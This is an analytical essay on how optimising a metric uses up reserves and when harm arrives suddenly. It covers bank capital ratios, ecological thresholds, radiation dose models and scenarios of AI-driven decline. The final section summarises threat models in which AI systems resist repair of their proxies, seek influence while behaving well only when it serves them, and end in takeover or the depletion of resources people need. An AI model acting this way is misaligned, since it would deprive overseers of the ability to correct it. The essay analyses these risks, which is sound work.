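Carlson and Doyle's optimised forest is also sensitive to small flaws, since a single tree planted in a firebreak lets fire through. They note that designers can protect against such flaws by accepting less than the peak yield. Similarly, in the four-attribute example, stopping at 95% of the proxy's maximum leaves 2.2 units of each unmeasured attribute.

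Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest isn't meant to represent any particular system. They mention power grids and computer networks as having the same features, but don't test the model on them. The model does show how a system can lack a reserve for years without harm. The harm comes only when an unexpected shock arrives, so its timing depends on the shock as well as on the metric.

### Bank capital before 2008

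A bank's capital is roughly its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Holding more capital also lowers the return on equity, which is profit divided by capital. A bank that earns $1 a year on $100 of assets has a return of 10% with $10 of capital and 33% with $3, ignoring the interest on the extra borrowing. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would leave it with $7 of capital in the first case and none in the second.

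Regulators understood this incentive, and in the 1988 Basel Accord they agreed on an international minimum for bank capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk, then adds up the results. The leverage ratio is a simpler measure that divides capital by total unweighted assets.

A bank with $100 of assets and an average risk weight of 70% needs $5.60 of capital to meet the 8% rule. If the average weight falls to 40%, it needs only $3.20 to report the same 8% ratio.

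Something close to this happened, according to *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (Haldane, 2013). Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, found that the average risk weight at 17 large international banks fell by about 2 percentage points a year, from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% in 2011. From 1996, regulators increasingly let banks calculate the weights with their own models. As the weights fell, the banks' ratio of assets to capital rose (the correlation between the two was −0.6).

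Haldane thinks the more likely explanation for the lower weights is that banks nudged them down or moved into assets with low weights. Lower weights would be harmless if banks' assets had become about half as risky, or if banks had become twice as good at managing risk, but he thinks the crisis makes both explanations hard to believe. In a 2012 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 65% of firms reported some form of "RWA optimisation", meaning efforts to reduce their risk-weighted assets. The highest risk weights that UK banks gave to identical portfolios were three to five times the lowest.

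Capital was part of this metric, so it wasn't strictly an unmentioned attribute, but the banks influenced the estimate of how much capital they needed. Including a reserve in a metric does little to protect the reserve if the people being judged can lower the requirement.

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, tested whether leverage ratios or risk-weighted capital ratios better identified the banks that later failed. Of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. Their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

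The result reversed among about 8,500 US banks, most of them small. The table gives the coefficients from the logit regressions, which estimate how the odds of failure change with each ratio. A negative coefficient means that banks with more capital were less likely to fail.

| | Large global banks | US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | −0.37 (significant at 1%) | −0.01 (not significant) |
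| Risk-weighted ratio | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.06 (significant at 1%) |

Among the large banks, an extra percentage point on the leverage ratio lowered the odds of failure by about 31%. The estimate for the risk-weighted ratio is smaller and imprecise, but it isn't zero, so that ratio may have contained some information. Among the US banks, an extra point on the risk-weighted ratio lowered the odds by only about 6%, and the large sample helped make this effect statistically significant.

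Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. Risks may be easier to weigh at small, simple banks. Alternatively, US banks already had to meet a leverage rule, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets while complying with it. By Goodhart's law, the leverage ratio would then have become a weaker predictor of failure in the one sample where it was a target. A third regression is consistent with both explanations. Among US banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with higher leverage ratios failed more often. These banks must have had higher average risk weights, so the weights did reflect real differences in risk at small banks.

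Haldane lists eight studies, including his own with Madouros, and concludes that leverage predicted failure at least as well as risk-weighted ratios, and usually better. He adds that no capital ratio predicts failure very well. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in some circumstances. VoxEU's *Why supervisors should continue measuring financial risks*, a reply to Haldane, blames supervisors' failure to detect and act on imbalances more than the method of setting capital requirements.

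These comparisons are good evidence that thin reserves made large banks more likely to fail, but weaker evidence that pursuing a metric made the reserves thin, because they compare banks at a single date. The claim about the metric depends on the long decline in risk weights, which has more than one possible cause.

### Rules that protect the reserve

An optimiser won't use up the whole reserve if the metric gives it enough weight. In the four-attribute example, suppose the proxy counts each unmeasured attribute at a fraction w of its true value. The optimiser then keeps n = w × m. If w is one-half, it keeps 3.2 units of each unmeasured attribute, and total welfare is 19 out of a possible 20. A weight of one-seventh is enough to keep the 1 unit that people need.

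This tolerance for a wrong price comes from the curved constraint. If the attributes themselves had to add up to at most 20, any price below the true value would leave the reserve at zero. A legal minimum would protect the reserve under either constraint.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser must hold all unmentioned attributes constant, and the proxy matches people's welfare in every other respect, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in welfare. They concede that this is hard to apply to a large and unknown set of attributes. Neth adds that if people could measure everything that matters, they would have little reason to use a proxy. These problems are smaller for a single reserve that people can identify and measure, such as the water in an aquifer or the capital in a bank. Setting a minimum level for such a reserve also has an advantage over Neth's suggestion to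 stop optimising when welfare starts to fall, since welfare may not fall until the reserve is gone.

Haldane and Madouros favour limits for banks for a similar reason. Over about 30 years, regulators had moved from restricting risk towards pricing it. Pricing works well if regulators get the price right, but simple limits work better if they get it wrong. But they thought the new international minimum leverage ratio of 3% was too low, because the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

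Canada had a limit of this kind before the crisis. According to the Bank of Canada's *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage* (2009), the standard rule capped a bank's assets at 20 times its capital. New banks could have a limit as low as 5 times capital, and many small banks operated at multiples of 10 to 12. From 2000, regulators allowed banks in good standing to raise their limits.

A cap of 20 requires at least $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, whatever the risk weights. If both rules count capital in the same way, the cap is stricter than the 8% risk-weighted rule only when the average risk weight is below 62.5%. At an average weight of 40%, for example, the risk-weighted rule requires only $3.20.

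A later Bank of Canada paper, summarised in Central Banking's *Leverage constraints*, found that leverage at the major Canadian banks stayed largely stable before the crisis, compared with leverage at institutions in countries without such a cap. This is consistent with a mandate protecting the reserve, but Canada is a single country, and other features of its banking system may have helped keep leverage stable.

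The usual objection to a leverage limit is that it treats all assets alike, so a bank can comply and still take more risk. The evidence for this is mixed. Haldane cites a study by Furlong of around 100 US bank holding companies after regulators introduced a leverage rule in 1981. The banks became riskier on average, but those constrained by the rule behaved no differently from the others. Combining a leverage limit with a risk-weighted capital requirement reduces the problem, because riskier assets raise the risk-weighted requirement and lower risk weights don't affect the leverage requirement. The Bank of Canada paper recommends a leverage limit as a complement to risk weights.

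Capital that a bank must hold at all times is of little use in a crisis, because a bank with a fixed minimum of $5 can absorb losses only with what it has above $5. Canada's current rules reduce this problem by making part of the requirement adjustable. The Canadian Bankers Association, the industry's trade body, describes a baseline of 10.5% of risk-weighted assets, another 1% for the largest banks, a "stability buffer" of 0 to 4%, and a separate limit on leverage. Lowering the stability buffer in bad times would free capital to cover losses.

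These requirements add up to at most 15.5%, but Canadian banks had an average total capital ratio of 17.1% at the end of 2023. An optimiser that treated capital purely as a cost would hold only the minimum. The banks probably hold more because falling below a requirement is expensive, so even capital above the minimum has value to them.

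## How often does measured damage show a threshold?

Economists have hardly any data on high levels of warming, so they mostly have to assume the shape of the curve relating damage to warming. Ecologists have far more data, from thousands of field experiments in which they warmed, fertilised or otherwise disturbed plots of land and water. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) searched 4,601 measurements for thresholds and rarely found any.

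### Three tests on 4,601 measurements

The team divided 24 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, into 36 cases, such as the effect of fertiliser on plant growth. Each measurement compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, recording how strong the pressure was and by what factor the response differed.

If each site has a threshold, sites should respond little under weak pressure and a lot under strong pressure. At intermediate pressures, responses should vary widely because some sites will have crossed their thresholds and others won't. The team ran three tests on each case.

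| Question | Cases with a significant result (out of 36) |
|---|---|
| Do responses change with pressure? | 23 |
| Is the spread of responses much wider at some pressures than at others? | 8 |
| Do responses fall into two separate groups? | 0 |

Gradual damage would also give a positive answer to the first question, so only the other two questions can point to a threshold. Of the eight cases where the spread changed, it grew only at the highest pressure in three and shrank in two. The other three look like thresholds: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests.

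The team also pooled all the cases on a common scale of pressure. The spread of responses increased only in the top 3.5% of the range. But even at the weakest pressures, some responses were more than fivefold changes, so gradual damage can still be severe.

These results concern processes such as plant growth and feeding rates. The team excluded studies of human health and the economy, so the results do not directly measure harm to people.

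### Absent, not reached or not detectable?

A study may find no threshold because none exists, because the pressure never reached it, or because the data could not reveal it. If the logistic damage function has a threshold at a gap of 60 and k = 0.5, measurements that stop at a gap of 40 would show almost no harm, however precise they were. Measurements up to 100 would cover the threshold, but enough noise could still hide it.

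Hillebrand and colleagues checked the third possibility by simulating data with and without thresholds. Without noise, their tests together found the thresholds in nearly every scenario. As noise increased, the test for two groups soon failed completely, and the test for a changing spread became much weaker unless all systems shared the same threshold. They describe the spread test's tolerance for noise somewhat inconsistently, calling the test reliable only for nearly ideal data in the main text but reporting high reliability at small to moderate noise levels in the methods section.

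The two-group test fails when noise blurs the two groups into a single peak. Suppose half the sites have crossed a threshold, and noise spreads the responses in each half into a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The combined distribution has two peaks only if the centres of the curves are more than 2σ apart. If they are closer, it has a single peak, and taking more measurements won't reveal a second.

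In the pooled data, the response typically changed by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in either direction. If that were all noise around zero, σ would be between 0.6 and 1.0 on the natural log scale, and a threshold would have to change the response by a factor of roughly three to eight to produce the two peaks the test looks for. Individual cases may be less noisy, but finding no two-peaked cases is still only weak evidence against thresholds of moderate size.

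Lade and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*. They argue that when researchers combine data from many systems, noise and differences in where thresholds lie can hide the thresholds. A threshold can also move over time, or occur on a different scale from the one researchers observe. Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) replied that they had never claimed thresholds don't exist, only that they are hard to detect and therefore hard to use in managing risk.

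Hillebrand chose meta-analyses partly to address the objection that the pressures were too weak to reveal a threshold, according to *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, his account of how the project developed. Many experiments apply pressures stronger than any that ecosystems face today, such as the warming expected in future.

This answers the objection if harm depends on the current pressure, but not if a buffer absorbs the pressure first. The experiments rarely lasted longer than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. In the earlier example, a steady draw of 5 units a year took 33 years to empty the buffer. To see any harm within three years, an experimenter would need a draw of more than 35 units a year, which is more than seven times as large.

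Hillebrand and colleagues see no strong reason why longer experiments should reveal more thresholds, but buffers provide one. They add that the idea would be untestable if its supporters could always say that a study with a negative result was too short. However, it can be tested wherever researchers can measure how much of the buffer remains, as they can with the water level in a well.

Historical records cover much longer periods, but the team left out fossil data because people had not caused the changes in it. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* introduces a collection of studies based largely on sediments, and responds that these records contain several cases of ecosystems reorganising under outside pressure. The records show that large changes happen, but we can't tell from a collection of known changes how common they are.

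### The evidence for sudden shifts

The best-known case for thresholds is *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, a 2001 review by Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues. It describes lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans that switched to a very different state, in some cases after only gradual changes in conditions.

On Caribbean reefs, nutrients washing off the land helped algae grow, but fish ate enough to keep them short. When people caught too many of these fish, sea urchins multiplied and ate the algae instead, and the reefs still recovered from a hurricane. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae quickly overgrew the coral. Fishing had been using up the reefs' spare grazing capacity, and the disease determined when the damage appeared.

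Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift does not prove that a system has two stable states. A system with only one stable state at each level of pressure can still respond steeply around a critical level. A steep response is enough to explain sudden harm, but the distinction matters a great deal for recovery, because two stable states lead to hysteresis.

The evidence is strongest for shallow lakes, because researchers can experiment on them. Temporarily removing many of the fish from a cloudy lake can clear the water permanently if the nutrient level is not too high. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, underwater plants disappeared around 1970 as phosphorus increased. They returned in the 1990s, at a much lower phosphorus level than when they disappeared.

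Even lake experiments can mislead if they are too short. *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) describes another Dutch lake, Zwemlust, which stayed clear for six years after such a treatment and then began to turn cloudy again. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that field observations alone can never settle whether a system has two stable states. They had also warned, before Hillebrand's study, that tests for two groups often miss them in the small datasets typical of ecology.

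The other cases meet a variety of standards.

| Case | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow lakes | Experiments on whole lakes, and different thresholds for damage and recovery | Deeper lakes may respond smoothly |
| Caribbean reefs | Observed shift, with causes worked out afterwards | No known event that reverses it |
| The Sahara's change to desert about 5,000 years ago | Dust in ocean sediment, and climate models | No experiment is possible |
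| North Pacific shifts around 1977 and 1989 | Jumps in an index built from 100 climate and biological records | May be part of a long natural cycle |

Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) raise the objection about the Pacific in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, citing an analysis of longer records. They reviewed 35 experiments that could show whether a system has more than one stable state. They counted a state as stable only if it lasted long enough for all the organisms originally present to be replaced.

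| | Two or more stable states | One stable state | Conclusive experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 21 |

The other 14 experiments were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the laboratory and the field only about 3% of the time. Laboratories keep conditions constant, which may make stable states easier to find there. Researchers choose which systems to test, so we can't take 13 out of 21 as the frequency of such states in nature. The eight negative results rule out a second stable state, but the response in those systems could still be steep.

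Schröder and colleagues found no positive results in marine habitats, but later field experiments in Moorea, French Polynesia, produced one. *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs* reports that seaweed could persist as an alternative to coral in the island's lagoon, but not on the outer reef, where animals grazed at a different rate. Coral reefs can therefore have two stable states in one place and only one nearby.

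In the recent paper *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, Chen, Dong and colleagues still call controlled experiments the gold standard of evidence, but they are developing ways to use surveys because experiments take so long. *Nonlinear thinking in ecology and evolution*, a review of thresholds in nutrient ratios, notes that a threshold can exist at one level of a system but not at another. For instance, a threshold for individual organisms may not appear in the whole ecosystem.

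### What a list of regime shifts can tell us

The Regime Shifts Database, led by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, is the largest systematic collection and links to more than 3,000 case studies. In *The Regime Shifts Database*, Biggs, Peterson and Rocha (2018) define regime shifts as large, persistent and usually unexpected changes, and describe the evidence as scattered and very uneven.

The database's classification scheme, in a Regime Shifts Database document from 2013, has three grades for whether a type of shift exists:

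- **Speculative** means that researchers have proposed the shift but have little evidence for it yet.
- **Contested** means that there is reasonable evidence on both sides.
- **Well established** means that the literature widely agrees that the shift exists.

The top grade therefore requires agreement among researchers, not a particular experiment. The scheme separately records whether the evidence comes from models, ancient records, present-day observations or experiments. The poster *Regime Shifts in Ecosystem Services*, by Biggs, Peterson and colleagues, grades several famous examples as contested, including the change from forest to savanna, the loss of Arctic summer ice and the collapse of the heat- and salt-driven ocean circulation.

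A change can also be in the database without being fast, because the scheme allows for shifts that take anywhere from weeks to centuries. A century-long shift may be sudden compared with changes in the Earth's orbit, but not compared with a human life.

We can't tell how often thresholds occur from a list of positive cases unless we also know how many systems were checked and had none. Hillebrand and colleagues suspect that such negative results seldom get published, because a single study that finds no threshold makes a weak paper. Their own data largely avoid this bias because the original researchers weren't looking for thresholds, but those researchers also didn't design their experiments to detect them. Lists of positive cases may therefore overstate how common thresholds are, while Hillebrand and colleagues' data may understate it, so neither gives a reliable frequency.

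Scheffer and Carpenter would put the burden of proof on those who deny that a system has two stable states, because wrongly assuming that damage is reversible could have very serious consequences. Lade and colleagues likewise argue that even an uncertain threshold can encourage caution. In behavioural experiments, knowing that a threshold existed was enough for people to avoid overusing a resource.

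Hillebrand and colleagues reply that the participants in those experiments knew the threshold was real, something managers rarely know. They also fear that officials will treat a limit as a target. Fishing quotas are often set at the upper end of the recommended range, and farmers use pesticides at the highest permitted level even where half as much would protect the crop equally well. This is Goodhart's law applied to a safety limit. If there is a threshold, treating the limit as a target would keep the load close to it.

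### Thresholds for radiation and toxic chemicals

Radiation scientists and toxicologists usually mean something different by a threshold: a dose below which there is no harm at all. A linear no-threshold (LNT) model makes the added risk proportional to the dose D, however small it is:

R = βD

A simple threshold model gives no added risk up to a dose T, and above that

R = β(D − T)

Neither model produces a sudden rise in harm, and the threshold mainly delays the harm. Suppose the dose grows by one point a year from 0 to 100. The LNT model has the baseline rise time of 80 years. With a threshold of 60, harm starts in year 60 and then grows in a straight line, so its rise time is 32 years, much shorter than the baseline but still much longer than the 8.8 years of the logistic curve with k = 0.5.

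Low-dose data rarely show which model is right because the models' predictions differ so little. Suppose a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, and radiation adds 5 percentage points to that risk per sievert, a unit that measures dose by its likely biological effect. The 5-point figure is rounded but close to those used in radiation protection. The table shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the added deaths at the 5% significance level.

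| Dose | Added risk under LNT (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 millisieverts | 5 | 1,200 |
| 100 millisieverts | 0.5 | 118,000 |
| 10 millisieverts | 0.05 | 11.8 million |

Dividing the dose by 10 multiplies the required number of people by 100. Even in a study of that size, a small difference in smoking rates could distort the result. If smoking adds 15 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, an exposed group with one percentage point more smokers would have a cancer death rate 0.15 percentage points higher, three times the effect of 10 millisieverts.

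Regulators therefore have to choose a model without decisive low-dose evidence. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as a prudent basis for limits, and in 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US commission to reconsider its reliance on the model and gave it 18 months to issue revised rules.

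Regulators commonly assume that toxic chemicals have a threshold for effects other than cancer, but they assume none for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. To set a limit, they have traditionally taken the highest dose at which an animal study showed no harm and divided it by a safety factor, often 100. The safety factor is needed partly because a small study can miss harm. If none of 50 animals falls ill, the true risk could still be almost 6%.

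### Different thresholds spread harm over time

Like personal breaking points, the sharp thresholds of individual communities add up to a gradual rise in total harm if they are spread widely enough. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the middle 80% span about 2.6σ. If the gap grows by one point a year, the rise time of total harm is about 26 years for σ = 10 points and about five years for σ = 2. Scheffer and Carpenter describe the same effect in a drying climate, where forest disappears first from dry sites and survives much longer on moist ones. Models suggest that hysteresis can persist across the whole landscape even when the decline is smooth.

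A shared buffer removes this protection. In the earlier example, communities had separate buffers of between 50 and 150 units, and their failures were spread over about 16 years. If the same communities pool their buffers, with an average of 100 units each, they all go short at once in year 41.6, nine years after the weakest would have failed on their own.

Contagion also brings failures closer together in time, because each community that fails adds to the load on the rest. For example, patients from a closed hospital go to the hospitals that are still open. Suppose thresholds average 60 points with a standard deviation σ of 10, and the load on each community is G + cF, where F is the share that has already failed and c is the extra load if all fail. If failures spread quickly, the rise time is about 2.6σ − 0.8c.

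| Extra load if all communities fail, c | Rise time of total harm |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 25.6 years |
| 10 points | 17.6 years |
| 20 points | 9.6 years |
| 30 points | 1.6 years |

When c exceeds about 2.5σ (25 points here), the system has a fold. With c = 30, failures accumulate gradually until 27% of communities have failed. The next small increase in the gap then sets off a cascade that raises the total to about 90%, even though the communities' own thresholds vary as much as before.

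## Do scenarios of AI-driven decline have this shape?

Several researchers have described how a society that relies heavily on AI could decline without any single dramatic failure. Most wrote stories rather than models, so it takes some interpretation to identify the gap, the buffer and the harm, and to tell whether the author has a reason to expect a threshold.

### A gradual loss of steering

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of AI, one of them gradual (Part I). He argues that machine learning helps most with goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. In the gradual scenario, the measures diverge from what people want as companies and governments hand over more decisions to such systems. Police forces might end up hiding their failures and creating a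 false sense of security.

The gap here is the share of society's decisions that AI systems make in pursuit of measurable goals. Harm stays low at first because people notice bad proxies and repair them. Christiano expects these repairs to work until the systems become too complex for people to understand. People then hand the repairs to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals, and millions of optimisers resist large-scale reforms.

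The ability to make repairs is more like the yearly refill of a buffer than its stock. Suppose people can repair 100 bad proxies a year, and the number that appear each year starts at zero and grows by two a year. People can keep up for 50 years. A backlog then builds up, reaching 100 proxies after 10 more years and 400 after 20. Because the backlog grows with the square of the time since people fell behind, harm accelerates as it does under the quadratic damage function, but it doesn't become sudden.

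Resistance to repairs changes this. If each unrepaired proxy reduces the number of repairs people can make each year by 0.2, they can't repair anything about 13 years after the backlog first appears. By then the backlog is 500 proxies, compared with 170 without resistance. Christiano expects resistance but doesn't estimate its strength, so his argument supports delayed harm better than it supports a collapse.

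*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons why people might fail to reverse the trend. Those who avoid AI systems fall behind competitors who use them, and those who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. The systems may also make people richer for a time, which makes it hard to tell whether the systems do more harm than good. Eventually society may be unable to function without them, or they may resist attempts to fix them.

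One historical parallel for Clarke's argument is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns to keep up with the others, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict. Another parallel is the spread of farming, which shows a form of hysteresis. Farming persisted partly because people lost the hunting and gathering skills they would have needed to go back.

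Part I has no threshold. Christiano calls it "going out with a whimper" and writes that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. But he adds in the comments below the post that the period could look "pretty brief" to an onlooker. He expects AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive shortly before a singularity, a time of extremely fast technological progress. He guesses that about a year might pass between people losing their ability to steer society and a takeover by robot armies.

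This kind of harm is sudden because the gap widens quickly, not because of the shape of the damage function. Christiano's comment is therefore a reason to expect rapid harm, but not from a steadily widening gap.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, comes closer to describing a threshold. He thinks intermediate outcomes are unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly all control. A fish stock near its point of no return is unstable in the same way. Shulman presents his view as an impression, without a model.

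It's also unclear how much welfare people lose in Part I. Some readers imagine that everyone alive lives well but has little say over the future, while others imagine that daily life gets worse. Harm grows with the gap from the beginning if it means loss of influence, but it may come very late or not at all if it means lost well-being.

In Christiano's Part II, the decline is explicitly sudden. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well only as long as that serves them. Eventually society reaches a point where it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and a local shock then sets off a chain of failures. Richard Ngo objects in the comments that this account doesn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. Part II therefore assumes a threshold beyond which society can't recover, but doesn't specify where it is.

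### Shouldn't some of the harm be visible already?

At the end of the 2010s, critics of Part I argued that if the catastrophe is gradual, its early stages should be noticeable well before AI can do everything people can. Machine learning was already in wide use when they made this argument.

They also argued that people usually notice when an optimiser goes wrong. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems, and later used it to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

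Defenders of Part I reply that Dantzig could ignore the plan. Newer systems, they say, can act before anyone has checked their decisions, and their mistakes are harder to notice than 500 gallons of vinegar. Some add that the scenario applies only when AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, so history offers no real precedent. Others think the harm is already visible. Zvi, commenting on Christiano's post, writes that society has little ability left to pursue anything it can't measure quickly, and that machine learning has made this much worse.

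These replies are hard to reconcile. Today's social problems aren't evidence for the scenario if it begins only when AI runs most of the economy, but if they are evidence for it, the harm isn't arriving late.

A calculation shows how much we could learn from seeing no harm so far. Suppose we start with equal probabilities for three views: that harm grows in proportion to the gap, that it arrives late, and that it never arrives. The chance of seeing no harm by now might be 10% on the first view, 95% on the second and 100% on the third. If we see no harm, our probabilities should change as follows.

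| View | Before | After seeing no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows in proportion to the gap | 33% | 5% |
| Harm arrives late | 33% | 46% |
| Harm never arrives | 33% | 49% |

The objection therefore doesn't rule out late harm. But the observation is also consistent with harm never coming, so it gives us no reason to think harm will come late rather than never.

A prediction of late harm can be tested before the catastrophe only if its author names something measurable, like a buffer in ecology, that must already be changing for the prediction to be true.

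For Part I, this measure could be the share of bad proxies that people manage to repair, or the time they need to repair one. If AI took on more decisions for years and neither figure got worse, the scenario would become less likely, even before the predicted harm was due. Christiano doesn't propose a measure like this. Without one, the scenario is very hard to refute, because the harm would come late and we might see none yet even if the scenario were right.

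### A production web that uses up what people need

Physical reserves play a larger part in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or outside suppliers.

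The gap is the amount of land, material and equipment that these companies use for their own production instead of for people. At first, people see little harm because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. The cheap goods also make it hard to bring an antitrust case, since antitrust policy focuses on consumer welfare. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then dwindle until people can't survive.

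In these scenarios, the buffer is farmland, water and oxygen, which machines don't need. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains why an optimiser wouldn't preserve a reserve that contributes nothing to its goal. The threshold is also real, because people need a minimum amount of water and oxygen to live.

But Critch doesn't estimate how large the stocks are or how fast the companies would use them, so he can't say how long the last phase would take. He writes that the resources run out "gradually". The stocks also differ in size, and some regions would run short of drinking water long before anyone ran short of oxygen. Deaths might therefore occur over a long period.

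Critch argues in more detail that the gap would keep widening. He tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with their engineers. In a third, banks automate too, and countries with strict regulations have to loosen them or lose economic importance. The outcome is the same each time because competition rewards faster production, no matter who takes each step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". If he is right, stopping one company or one AI system would do little to slow the trend.

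One objection is that an automated company could still serve its shareholders, who would have no reason to let it destroy their own water supply. The slow scenarios also require people to fail to coordinate for years, even after they understand the danger.

A faster version takes about two years. Its main actors are decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and run businesses without human managers. They eventually build factories that each produce five more a day until their own resources run out. If none shut down, the number of factories would grow sixfold every day, and they would go from covering 1% of the available land to all of it in less than three days. In the story, though, the expansion takes months. Harm is sudden in this version mainly because the gap grows exponentially, so it isn't an example of a steadily widening gap.

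### Weakened resilience and a triggering event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

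The growing disruption is the gap, and society's resilience is the buffer. As on the Caribbean reefs, the timing of the harm depends on an outside shock.

A simple model can show when such a collapse would be likely. Suppose resilience starts at 100 units and falls by one unit a year. Shocks arrive at random, once a year on average, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 units, so large shocks are much rarer than small ones. Society collapses at the first shock that exceeds its remaining resilience.

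| Year | Remaining resilience | Chance that a given shock causes collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 80 | 20 | 1.8% |
| 90 | 10 | 14% |
| 95 | 5 | 37% |

The chance of a collapse within the first 50 years is about 0.02%, but there is an 80% chance that it comes between years 81 and 96. A steady loss of resilience can therefore lead to a late and sudden collapse even if shocks don't become larger or more frequent.

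This result depends on people not rebuilding their resilience. In practice, minor crises might prompt them to do so, as a bank failure can lead to stricter capital rules. Kasirzadeh also doesn't propose a unit for resilience. Her hypothesis assumes that critical thresholds exist, so it explains how a collapse could happen but isn't independent evidence for those thresholds.

### Institutions that no longer need people

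In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to correct them.

Losses in one area can worsen losses in others. For example, companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and culture, and weaker laws make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over society in this way, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

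In their account, the gap is the share of roles that AI has taken over, and the buffer is the remaining need for people. They argue that the decline would be gradual and would reinforce itself, but they don't derive a rate or a threshold. The need for people might fall in proportion to automation, or it might stay high until automation is nearly complete. Economic models can help distinguish these possibilities, because wages partly reflect how much an economy needs workers.

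### Why steady automation can make wages collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as the ability to perform all the tasks that humans can. The model divides work into many small tasks. People can do all of them, while capital, which includes computers and robots, can do only the automated ones. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage in one limits the value of the rest.

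Let Φ be the share of tasks that capital can do. If there are K units of capital and L units of labour, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. As long as L/(1 − Φ) is smaller than K/Φ, labour is the bottleneck, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital.

Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. It raises output by letting plentiful capital do more of the tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. The first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels. Labour stops being the bottleneck when the two amounts per task are equal, which happens at

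Φ = K/(K + L)

Beyond this point, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are 10 units of capital and 1 unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). If we set productivity to 1, their formulas for output Y and the wage w become

Y = [Φ⁵/10,000 + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4)

w = Y⁵ × (1 − Φ)⁵

These give the following values.

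| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

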